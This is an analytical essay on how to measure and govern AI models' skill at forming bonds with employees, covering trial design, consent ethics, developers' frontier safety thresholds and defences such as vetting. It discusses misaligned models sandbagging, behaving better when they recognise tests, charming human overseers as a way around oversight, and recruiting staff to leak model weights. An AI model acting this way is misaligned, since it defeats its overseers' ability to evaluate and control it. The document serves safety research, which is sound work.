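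A test can detect more if it measures how readily people comply, not only whether they do. Psychologists still run shortened versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments from the 1960s, in which a scientist tells participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. In one such experiment, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) compared people who had first taught the victim with people who only tested him. Each group had 40 people, and 77.5 percent of the teachers obeyed to the end, compared with 90 percent of the examiners. The difference was not statistically significant, and reliably detecting one of that size would have taken about 130 people per group. But the experimenter had to urge the teachers on significantly more often. The workplace trial could likewise record how many times the partner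 had to ask and how long people hesitated.

### Why the rarest acts need inference

For a rare act that doubles in frequency, the formula simplifies to about 23.5 divided by the original rate. If a bond raised the share of people who would break a serious rule from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the trial would need about 2.4 million people per group.

A smaller trial could easily find nobody who broke the rule. If none of 430 people did, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent employees would break the rule is about three in four. The uplift ratio also becomes unreliable when successes are this rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat infinite uplift, where people could do nothing without AI, as a sign of a new and dangerous ability. But if human partners never succeeded without AI and succeeded once with it, a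 single participant would make uplift infinite.

Researchers also can't ask people to commit a real crime, however many volunteers they have. They have to observe a milder act and estimate how many people would go further:

P(severe act) = P(mild act) × P(severe act | mild act)

*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2007) describes an obedience experiment that Burger stopped at 150 volts, when participants first heard the victim demand to be released. In Milgram's data, 79 percent of those who went past that point continued to the maximum of 450 volts, so Burger could estimate how many of his own participants would have done the same. His full paper, also titled *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009), reports that the 70 adults he tested in 2006 obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's participants.

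Burger could make this estimate only because Milgram had already let people continue to the end. Nobody has such data for loyalty to an AI, so the second term in the equation is unknown. The obedience results can't be used to estimate it either. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which about 55 percent of people obeyed fully when stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11 percent when it didn't. An engineer using an assistant in a text window can close the window without a face-to-face confrontation.

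Another option is to vary how much money people risk by breaking the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent broke it when they risked £5, 10 percent at £20 and 5 percent at £80. The rate would halve each time the amount quadrupled. Extending that pattern to the loss of a £50,000 salary gives a rate of 0.2 percent, but £50,000 is about 600 times the largest amount tested. The true rate might fall to zero as soon as people faced dismissal or prison, or it might level off because a few devoted people would break the rule whatever the consequences.

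Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether substitute tasks, called proxies, predict one another before relying on them. For instance, researchers could test whether people who skip a safety check for an assistant will also falsify an expense record for it in a different simulated workplace. In their example, a proxy would have to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. A proxy that failed would be useless for predicting theft. Passing would be only modest evidence that it predicts theft, because both tasks are harmless.

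Another way to study rare acts is to recruit people who are already strongly attached to an assistant. If they made up 1 percent of users and a tenth of them would break a rule for it, they would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average rate across all users, too little for an ordinary trial to detect. Among the strongly attached, detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would again take only about 430 people per group. Researchers can't randomly assign existing attachment, but they can randomly choose whether the familiar assistant or a new one makes the request.

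*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful. That approach suits the few people who break the rule, since interviews with five of them could show whether they acted from affection, boredom or a belief that it was all a game. But a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous also needs an estimate of how often it succeeds, which interviews can't provide.

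### Whether the model was really trying

A model may do poorly on a test because it can't build bonds, or only because it didn't try or lacked the right tools. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for efforts to bring out a model's full ability. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing models under the conditions most likely to increase harmful ability, including extra training, more computing power for each answer, supporting software and repeated practice.

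The software around a model matters a great deal to how well it can form relationships. A plain chatbot waits for the user to write and may forget earlier conversations. Gressel and colleagues built an agent that followed a daily agenda, summarised each day's chat and carried the summaries forward. After a long silence, it could send a light message to restart the conversation, but only if another model judged that the person was open to one. Testing the model without these additions would not have measured any effect they had.

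Researchers should write the model's instructions as carefully as they build the software. Attachment in the British trial peaked at moderate warmth, so telling the model to be as warm as possible, as many developers would at first, may not work best. Researchers should try several approaches in small pilots and use only the best in the main trial. They should also test a version without the training to refuse manipulative requests, because a state that stole the model could remove that training.

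A model might also hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training that rewards successful bonding makes this harder, but the reward has to be based on people's later responses, not on how friendly the messages look. Testers can also use a steering vector like the one in the British trial, which does not rely on the model's cooperation. Neither method is conclusive, and the vector in that trial made a model warmer, which is different from making it skilful.

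A model that recognises a test is a bigger problem for measuring propensity than for measuring capability. In the bond-building group, the model has been told what to do and may do its best even if it knows it is in a trial. The default group is meant to show what the model does unprompted, and a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well. Some recent models have often recognised tests of their alignment.

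Using real participants makes the model less likely to suspect a test, because their conversations look like ordinary use, but a fictional company with an unusually simple approval system may still make it suspicious. Researchers could give the default model real work, read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, and compare its behaviour with and without those signs. They should also count the model's unprompted attempts to deepen the relationship or ask for favours during the month, because the scripted request on the last day can't show whether the model would have asked on its own.

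### Simulated users, company records and real workplaces

Developers release models too often to run a month-long trial on each one, so they need a faster screening test. A second model playing the employee can go through a simulated month in minutes. Researchers could run thousands of these simulations to find out which instructions produce the most sustained attempts at bonding, and which models should be tested with people. As with other simulated users, the simulated employee's decision about the transfer would be weak evidence of what a real employee would decide.

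An even simpler screen is an automated score for relationship-seeking behaviour, like the one Kirk and colleagues used. To turn such scores into predictions, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a statistical model fitted to earlier human trials:

predicted uplift = (β₁ × score on test 1) + (β₂ × score on test 2) + …

Developers would estimate each weight β from the earlier trials. They would then repeat the human trial only for spot checks or when predicted uplift passed a set level. The method needs many human trials first, because results from five models can't determine the weights of ten tests. A straight-line formula would also misjudge the effect of warmth, which works best in moderation.

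Companies' own records could help researchers study rare cases, because a service with 100 million users can compare groups far larger than 23,500. If a developer gave a warmer version of its model to a random share of users, it could count how many came back after a bad experience, followed the model's advice against their own stated plans, or begged the model not to change. Records from planned retirements and accidental outages would also show which users became distressed when a model disappeared.

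Chat records have a serious gap, though, because they rarely show what a person does at work. A user may write that she has approved a transfer when she hasn't, or approve it and not mention it. The most attached users also differ from others in ways the records may not show. Because users did not choose to take part in an experiment on their loyalty, any such study would need strict privacy rules and outside review.

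Researchers could study employees in their real jobs using methods like phishing tests, in which an organisation sends its own staff a simulated scam email and records who falls for it. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a study at a Norwegian hospital, recorded whether 819 people clicked, but its survey analyses covered only 62 people. Data on behaviour is therefore much easier to collect at scale than explanations for it. An AI company could similarly have its internal assistant ask staff to skip a check that is harmless to skip.

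That exercise would involve the right people and the right job, which no online trial can offer. It would still have too few participants to measure a rare act, and news of it would spread around the office within a day. Unlike most people who click on a phishing email, the engineer would know she was breaking a rule. If the exercise used an assistant that staff had confided in for months, it might also damage their trust in every later tool.

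### Consent, stopping rules and the end of the bond

Participants can't give fully informed consent if the final request has to be kept from them. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) proposes a compromise called authorised deception. The consent form tells people that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an independent committee has approved this, and that they will be given an explanation afterwards. People who don't want to be deceived can then decline to take part.

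The warning might make participants suspicious enough to spoil the results. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment with 68 psychology students in which a similar warning made no difference, but those students may have expected deception anyway. A month also gives participants a long time to look for the deception. Gressel and colleagues used authorised deception for a week, and their volunteers still mostly believed the AI was human.

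Researchers can reduce the deception in the trial by telling participants from the start that the company is fictional. Slater, Antley and colleagues restaged Milgram's experiment in virtual reality (*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, 2006). Grzyb and Dolinski report that people in such virtual versions still feel considerable stress, so an openly fictional setting can produce real reactions. But breaking a rule at a company that doesn't exist may feel harmless, so the bonus and the promise to keep a secret would have to be believable.

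Screening protects people who might be badly affected. Burger excluded about 30 percent of applicants by phone, for reasons such as current psychotherapy or past trauma. Clinical psychologists then excluded more than 38 percent of those they interviewed, which left fewer than half of the original applicants. He acknowledged that each safeguard had a scientific drawback. In a trial of bonding, the drawback would be serious, since the people most likely to form an intense bond are probably among those a careful psychologist would exclude. The engineer, with her divorce and poor sleep, might be one of them.

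In the romance-baiting test, software searched messages for signs of anxiety or self-harm, and a researcher checked the chats twice a day. Under the stopping rules, moderate distress would have paused the chats and prompted a phone call the same day, and severe distress would have ended participation and brought in counsellors. No participant needed either. A month-long trial should also remove anyone whose attachment starts to displace sleep, work or friends. It would then lose some of its most informative participants, so researchers should count these removals and report the number as one of the trial's findings.

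Afterwards, researchers have to debrief participants, which means explaining the deception. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a phishing experiment at a ministry, staff learned the next day that the emails had been fake and that falling for them would have no consequences. Participants in the workplace trial would need the same assurance immediately and should be able to withdraw their data. But *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that debriefing can't fully repair the wrong, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened.

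Debriefing also can't undo attachment. A participant may understand that the assistant was following instructions and still miss it, because her attachment was real. The better the model does in the trial, the more losing it may hurt. Gressel and colleagues limited their study to seven days partly for this reason. Researchers running a longer trial should tell participants the end date at the start, let them say goodbye, and check on them over the following months.

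The British trial gives a reason for caution about making the assistant colder in the final days to weaken the bond gently, since a sudden change of manner might feel like rejection. Among people who chose to say goodbye, 15.8 percent of those with the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

These concerns are strongest for people already attached to an assistant, the group in which rare acts would be easiest to study. Miller and colleagues consider deception especially troubling when a patient's own doctor does the deceiving, because it exploits trust the patient formed for another purpose. An assistant that someone has relied on for a year is in a similar position. Researchers could ask such people what they would do for the assistant, or observe them with their full knowledge, but having the assistant deceive them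 would be very hard to justify.

A successful trial would also produce a tested method for winning people's loyalty. For this reason, Gressel and colleagues kept their agent's instructions private and offered its code only to verified researchers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes hold the plans for sensitive studies in secure registries, where independent experts could review the methods before data collection begins.

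## Which thresholds would matter

A trial could find that a model doubles the rate at which people break a rule for it, and the developer could still release the model. The result would bind the developer only if the developer had decided beforehand what result calls for extra safeguards. Large developers have published detailed rules of this kind for biological weapons and hacking. Their rules on manipulation are much less detailed, and they fit mass propaganda better than a model befriending one engineer.

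### Google's level for harmful manipulation

Google added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), still labels the level exploratory. A model reaches it if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes contexts, and if it is reasonable to think that this change would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The change can build up over a series of interactions.

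This wording covers a whole course of interactions, so it could include a bond that takes months to form. It doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so work on a team that controls a model's weights could be one. The word "systematically" is harder to satisfy. Winning over one approver in a thousand may be enough for a model, but it doesn't systematically change anyone's behaviour.

The reference to expected harm points the other way. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, which gives roughly:

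additional expected harm = [P(harm with the model) − P(harm without generative AI)] × size of the harm

Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a disastrous theft from 1 to 2 percent, and the theft would do $200 billion of damage. Expected harm would rise by $2 billion a year, even though the theft probably wouldn't happen in any given year. A rare betrayal could therefore meet a threshold based on expected harm.

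Google places the level under misuse, so it would cover a foreign intelligence service that used a model to cultivate the engineer, but not a misaligned model that befriended her for its own ends, however skilled the model was.

For a model at this level, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This is the second level of a RAND scale for protecting model weights, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures include a dedicated insider risk team and background checks on staff with sensitive access. Google says it doesn't recommend costlier security because the harm would come more slowly than in other areas and because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

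Both reasons apply better to propaganda, which journalists and opponents can see and answer, than to a private relationship, which the public cannot see. Such a relationship develops slowly but can end in an approval that takes seconds, after which nobody can get the files back. Google's recommendation may still be reasonable because its security levels are meant to stop people from stealing or altering the model, and a state that wanted an AI recruiter could probably use a model with public weights instead.

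Google recommends Security Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research. That level may include measures to prevent any one person from accessing the model's weights alone, which would directly limit what the engineer could do for her assistant. Under these rules, however, a model's skill at winning people over would not be a reason for Google to adopt such measures.

Google also judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with insider misuse of models that reach its misuse levels. Insider misuse here seems to mean employees abusing a model themselves, for instance to plan a cyberattack. An employee whom the model has won over is a different problem. Access restrictions would limit the damage she could do, but a background check at hiring can't detect a bond that forms later.

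### What Google tracks for misalignment

The April 2026 version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and cover harm that is significant but not severe. One of them, for misalignment, applies when a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

The definition names no social skill. The stealth test of Gemini 3 Pro described earlier used automated checks, although charming a human overseer is arguably also a form of stealth, since it is a way around oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" because outsiders cannot tell which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important tracked level to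 get right. Because the definition is vague, Google could add a test of influence over human overseers without rewriting it.

Google has not set a tracked level for manipulation, though it may add more levels later. A tracked level would suit the insider problem, because an improper transfer can seriously damage a company without being a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from its Tracked Categories, the capabilities that the company measures before each major release. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It added that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI said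 it would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse of its products, and it promised to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities".

A capability must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category. OpenAI didn't say which of them persuasion failed, but relationship-forming skill would fare as follows:

- **Plausible:** It probably passes, since one can describe a causal path from a bond to severe harm.
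- **Measurable:** It fails for now, because no existing evaluation closely tracks the danger.
- **Severe:** It passes only where an insider's access reaches something like the weights of a very dangerous model.
- **Net new:** The result is mixed. OpenAI asks whether the same actor could have achieved the outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A state could already recruit one engineer, but nobody could cheaply befriend thousands.
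- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** A bond is neither, but the theft of a model's weights is irremediable.

OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. Relationship-forming skill seems to belong there, since the criterion it most clearly fails is measurability. OpenAI did not put persuasion on that list either. Two of the list's five entries come close to covering relationship-forming skill. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access) when an attack requires it. The examples of undermining safeguards include a system colluding with the AI models that oversee it, but not with its human overseers.

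### What changed in 2026

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate set of rules written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Manipulation is the only one without tiers that describe increasingly dangerous models. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before it.

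The company's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Monitoring is a reasonable response to these because a campaign run through many accounts leaves patterns, but it is less effective against one long conversation that looks like good service.

The tiers for loss of control describe how autonomous a model is, how well it deceives and whether it can evade monitoring. OpenAI also counts conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it. The simulated blackmail described earlier would presumably qualify if a model did it outside a simulation. OpenAI does not mention a friendly request that obtained the same approval. However, this framework has a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, so one insider could more easily cause it.

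When OpenAI (2026) published these rules, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework too. The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security, and don't mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to class the Astra model as critically capable at hacking.

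OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's protections from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's investigators look for four problems after release: hacking, biological misuse, unauthorised copying of a model's abilities, and misbehaviour by the model itself. Manipulation isn't among them. The 2026 revisions have brought manipulation back as a legal category, but there is no sign that OpenAI has resumed tracking persuasion as a capability.

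The November document is more useful on timing. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI treats the move from isolated research to everyday staff use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's chat system and source code. Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily it can be monitored. Everyday use is also when a model would begin to spend months with someone like the engineer.

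### Anthropic's reports and the European code

Anthropic puts more weight on written assessments of overall risk. According to the GovAI review, the company has committed to publishing Risk Reports and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, covered six pathways to harm but did not include winning over staff as one of them.

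Even so, this approach could handle the skill more naturally than a single level does. For each pathway, the assessors could work out which employees the model would need and how likely it was to get their help, even if it had scored low on a persuasion test. But a report has no fixed threshold, so readers have to trust that the assessors considered the right pathways and had good reasons for calling a risk "very low".

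The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of how it meets the code, which probably explains why manipulation reappeared there a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI has not yet published a level at which a model would be too manipulative to release, and the summary does not mention trust or attachment.

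### Matching an average person

A developer could start by setting a low threshold, which a model would cross if it built trust as well as an average person does. To test whether a model had crossed it, researchers would randomly assign people to get to know either the model or an untrained human over several weeks, then compare how much each group trusted its partners.

Some models have probably already reached an easy version of this threshold. In the German closeness experiment and the romance-baiting test, an AI that people believed was human did at least as well as real human partners. Students who knew their partner was an AI felt less close to it, so an assistant that discloses it is an AI may not have reached the threshold yet.

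This threshold tracks harms that require only ordinary trust. For example, a reviewer might approve a model's code without checking it closely because the model has been reliable, or users might side with a companion against the company that wants to retire it. The threshold is a poor guide to the risk of theft, since the average person could not talk an engineer into a crime. It would also cover many harmless products. It would work better as an alert threshold, which prompts a developer to run a harder test, than as a trigger for expensive safeguards.

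### Matching a trained recruiter

A higher threshold would be matching the performance of a professional recruiter of spies. This threshold is relevant to misuse by a state, which could then use the model to replace some of its officers or give each of them far more targets. A test could compare the model with former intelligence officers, giving both the same instructions and the same pool of volunteers. A government institute would be better placed to run this test than a company, because it could find the officers and keep the methods secret.

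But conversation is only part of a recruiter's work, so a model could match the officer in text and still recruit fewer people. It could also do worse than the officer in text but be better at recruiting the engineer because it already knew him or her well. A test with strangers would not measure that advantage.

This threshold is also too high for a misaligned model that already works inside the company. Staff have less reason to suspect such a model, so it could succeed with less skill.

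### Cheap enough for thousands of targets

A model that is much worse than a recruiter could still be more dangerous if it costs very little to run. The relevant measure is:

cost per recruit = cost per target ÷ probability that a target agrees

Suppose a human officer costs $20,000 for each person cultivated and 2 percent agree, so each recruit costs $1 million. An AI that costs $160 per person and succeeds with only 0.1 percent would cost $160,000 per recruit, about one-sixth as much, despite a success rate 20 times lower. These figures are invented, except for the $160, which is the earlier estimate for eight months of a chatbot subscription.

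The advantage disappears when targets are scarce. If only 50 people can approve the transfer, the officer's service could expect to recruit one of them for $1 million. The AI would spend $8,000 but have only about a 5 percent chance of recruiting anyone. A cost-based threshold therefore suits harms with many possible targets, such as fraud, or attacks through any of the thousands of volunteers who maintain widely used software. It would miss a patient operation against one well-chosen engineer.

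To show that a model had crossed this line, a developer would need to know its success rate and the full cost of an operation, including finding targets and replacing accounts that get shut down. The developer would also have to repeat the calculation after release, even if the model hadn't changed, because if the price of running it fell by 90%, the cost per recruit could fall by almost as much.

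### Rule-breaking by vetted staff

The threshold closest to the engineer's case is reached when a model can get vetted staff to break a serious rule even though they know they are talking to an AI. It applies both to a misaligned model that wins over its own overseers and to an outsider who takes control of an assistant that staff already use. The workplace trial proposed earlier would show whether a model had reached this threshold, if the participants had been through the same vetting and training as real employees.

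A developer would have to decide how much rule-breaking is too much, which depends on its own checks. For example, if 200 people can approve a transfer, their risks are independent, and the developer accepts a 1 percent yearly chance that enough of them are won over to complete it, the developer can calculate the highest chance per person it can tolerate. If nobody in a trial breaks the rule, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ (number of participants), with 95 percent confidence, so the developer can also calculate how many participants it needs to show that a model is below that limit.

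| Loyal insiders needed for a transfer | Highest tolerable chance per person | Participants needed, if none breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1,350 | 4,000 |
| Three | 1 in 460 | 1,400 |

The same model could therefore be acceptable at a company that requires three approvals but far too dangerous at one that requires only one. A company with weak checks also needs an impractically large trial to show that it is safe, so adding an approver would be easier than proving that its staff are loyal. The figures are optimistic, because a shared model could win over several employees by the same method. They also depend on a month of bonding in a trial resembling a year at work, and on people treating a staged rule like a real one.

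The line doesn't cover people who help without breaking any rule, like an analyst who believes an alert was false. It also doesn't cover an AI that poses as a human, or the millions of users whose protests might delay a shutdown. A developer that adopted only this line would monitor for the most serious act but overlook the most common ones.

### Separate lines for misuse and misalignment

No single line covers both a state's recruiter and a misaligned assistant, because different things have to go wrong first:

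P(harm from misuse) = P(someone directs the model at insiders) × P(success | they do)

P(harm from misalignment) = P(the model tries unprompted) × P(success | it tries)

A developer should assume that somebody will try to misuse the model's relationship-forming skill, since intelligence services already recruit insiders. The threshold for misuse then has to depend on how much the model adds to what these services can already do, given both its skill and its cost. The test should allow the model to pose as human, because a spy agency would use it that way.

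For misalignment, the model's own inclinations matter as much as its skill. A likeable model with no hidden aims might never ask the engineer for anything improper. Google allows for this at its stealth level, where it can accept a model that is very unlikely to have the dangerous propensities. But some recent models recognise alignment tests and may behave better in them, so a developer can't rely much on good behaviour alone. A test of skill provides a second argument. If a model can't win over vetted staff even with instructions and help from researchers, the developer has less need to know whether it would try.

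When Google decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are just as capable, since releasing one more would then add little danger. That makes sense when the concern is a recruiter using the model, but it doesn't apply to misalignment, because a company's own assistant can influence its staff just as easily whether or not a rival has an equally charming model.

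Google requires protections against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, but it also reviews high-risk internal uses of models that reach its misalignment or AI research levels. A threshold for recruitment by a misaligned model would have to apply before staff start using the model every day. OpenAI relies on refusals, monitoring and access controls to stop malicious users, while for a misaligned model it looks for evidence that the model has good values, that oversight works, or that the system gives the model no way to cause the harm.

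Employees' loyalty to a model could also distort the decision about whether it has crossed a threshold. The people who know a model best, and so seem best qualified to judge it, are the ones it has had the most time to win over. The GovAI review criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. That is a governance weakness for most capabilities, but here it could also let an employee who is attached to the model make the decision. At least some of the judges should therefore be people who have never worked with the model.

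### Whether the skill needs a threshold of its own

The weakness of the evidence is one reason not to create a separate threshold. Nobody has shown that a bond with an AI makes a healthy person commit a serious offence, so any number would be partly a guess. The GovAI reviewer already thinks Google could justify its chosen levels better, and another poorly supported level would not help.

Developers set thresholds for harms that have never happened, and OpenAI accepts that new kinds of severe risk may require safeguards before they cause harm. Specialists know the steps in making a biological weapon, so they can test a model on each one. But nobody knows the steps by which affection for an AI becomes loyalty. This weak evidence justifies delaying a precise threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving the skill off the list of subjects to research.

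A more practical difficulty is that the skill is useful in ordinary products. Patients and pupils benefit from a model they trust, and a strict threshold might push developers towards colder assistants. Supporters can answer that crossing the threshold leads to safeguards, not a ban. OpenAI likewise says of its own thresholds that reducing a risk doesn't generally require reducing the capability. A company could keep a warm tutor for schoolchildren and a plainer assistant for the people who control its servers.

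That answer works less well here than for biology. A model can refuse a few dangerous questions about viruses without most users noticing, but warmth affects nearly every conversation. A company whose most popular product was about to cross the threshold would also have a strong commercial reason to decide that the threshold was set too low. Google's rules let it move an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible while the science is new, but it makes outside review more important.

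A stronger objection is that a separate threshold would overlap with general persuasion. Google's level already covers changes in behaviour over a course of interactions, and a bond is one way to produce them. If scores on existing persuasion tests predicted which models could win an insider's loyalty, a separate threshold would be redundant. The evidence so far suggests that they predict it poorly, since results often fail to carry over even between changing people's opinions and getting them to sign petitions. But that supports better tests, which developers could add under their existing rules.

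Google could name staff with access to model weights as a high-stakes context, test influence over weeks instead of minutes, and include influence over human overseers in its stealth level. OpenAI could make relationship-forming skill a Research Category. These changes would take much less work than adding a new risk domain and would cover both misuse and misalignment. The case for a separate threshold would become much stronger if a workplace trial found that bonds with a model made people break rules, and that models with low persuasion scores formed such bonds just as effectively as models with high scores.

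## Which defences reduce the risk

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to choose safeguards, each of which makes a different step between bond and harm less likely. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, halving any one of them halves the probability of harm. A company could halve the engineer's chance of growing attached to her assistant or her chance of getting the files out, but the two options differ greatly in cost and in how sure the company can be that they work.

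### Limits on the model's behaviour

A developer can weaken users' bonds with its model by changing how the model treats them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic roleplay with under-18s or present itself to them as a substitute for real-world relationships.

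Anthropic set out a similar policy in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. The engineer might well endorse eight months of sympathetic conversation, so this standard protects her welfare better than it protects her employer.

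OpenAI has published scores on emotional reliance since October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test in which another model grades whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. An October update raised compliance from 50 to 97 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In December, OpenAI reported scores of 93.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant and 95.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, compared with 78.5 percent for the previous Thinking model.

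In a newer test, a second model plays a difficult user through a long conversation, and OpenAI counts the share of ChatGPT's replies that comply with its policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores of 96.1 percent for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.9 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. GPT-6 Astra then improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. At 96.1 percent, about two replies in a conversation with fifty replies would break the policy, but OpenAI deliberately built the test from cases that its models had handled badly.

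All these scores describe the model's replies, and a model could comply every time while its users still grew attached to it. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or roughly 1.2 million of its approximately 800 million weekly users at the time. If the same share held among 200 employees who could approve a transfer, the chance that at least one showed these signs would be 26 percent. Those employees are not typical users, and being attached to a model does not necessarily make someone loyal to it. Still, a company can't rule out having an attached employee, so it should plan for one.

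In the British trial, making the model less relationship-seeking weakened users' bond with it only modestly. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a developer that merely toned down a very warm model could accidentally strengthen the bond. Limiting personal conversations looks more promising, since both month-long trials found that such conversations increased people's reliance on AI or their preference for it. An employer could therefore give staff an assistant that discusses only work and refers them to a person for everything else. Regularly deleting the assistant's memory would probably do little to prevent attachment, but it could disrupt any plan a misaligned model was pursuing across conversations.

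Clear statements that the model is an AI are a weaker defence still. They did little to prevent closeness in the German experiment, and the engineer has always known that her assistant is an AI. Such statements would spoil a romance scam or an operation like Jia Tan's if an AI ran it, but the people behind those operations would leave them out. Every limit in this group has the same weakness, since a state that trains its own model as a recruiter can ignore them all.

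Developers don't fully control a model's manner either. Reservoir Samples' *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, attributes model behaviour partly to design decisions and partly to how they generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. New products can also undermine a policy on dependence. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that follow up with their users by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI tested whether dots resist malicious emails and stay within their permissions. But an assistant that can message users first, like the agent in the romance-baiting test, has more chances to build a relationship than one that waits for them to write.

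### What colder models would cost users

Many people would lose something they value if developers made every model colder. The average loss might be small, since warm models made no lasting difference to wellbeing in the British trial. But someone with nobody else to talk to late at night could lose more, and she might switch from a colder ChatGPT to a companion app that makes her feel guilty for leaving.

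Much less is lost if only staff with sensitive access get the plainer assistant. There are only hundreds of them, they can use whatever they like at home, and their employer already restricts what they do at work. However, an employee who confides in a different AI at home can still form a bond with it, and a foreign service could be running that AI.

### Vetting and aftercare

Personnel security is the practice of making sure that people with access to valuable things are trustworthy and stay that way. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) examines what it can offer organisations that use AI. Paul Martin once ran the UK government body that protects national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. The paper treats the AI system itself as the insider, so applying its advice to an employee who has grown attached to an AI extends that advice, although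 security staff originally developed these measures for people.

Vetting checks a person's identity, criminal record and work history, and sometimes large debts or psychological vulnerabilities, before an employer trusts them. This is too early to catch an attachment that forms on the job. Vetting the engineer before her divorce, for example, would have found nothing. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned to harmful acts only after joining, and that even traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

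Repeating the checks every year would help less than one might hope, because the behaviour they look for is so rare. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would break a serious rule for an AI, and that a yearly screening catches 80 percent of such people but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

P(would break the rule | flagged) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.6%

Screening 200 employees would flag about ten, and in most years all ten would be innocent. The inputs to this estimate are invented and probably overstate the screening's accuracy, since practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors of insider risk. A flag could justify a friendly conversation with an employee, but it would hardly justify dismissing them.

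Aftercare is the support and attention an employer gives people once they have access. For the engineer, it might mean a manager who notices that she is exhausted, or a counsellor she can see during the divorce. Having someone else to confide in could weaken her bond with the AI, and dealing with her grievance before it grows could make betrayal less likely. The evidence is indirect. Herbig found that grievances often contribute to espionage, and texting a fellow student eased loneliness in the Canadian trial, but neither finding shows that support prevents betrayal.

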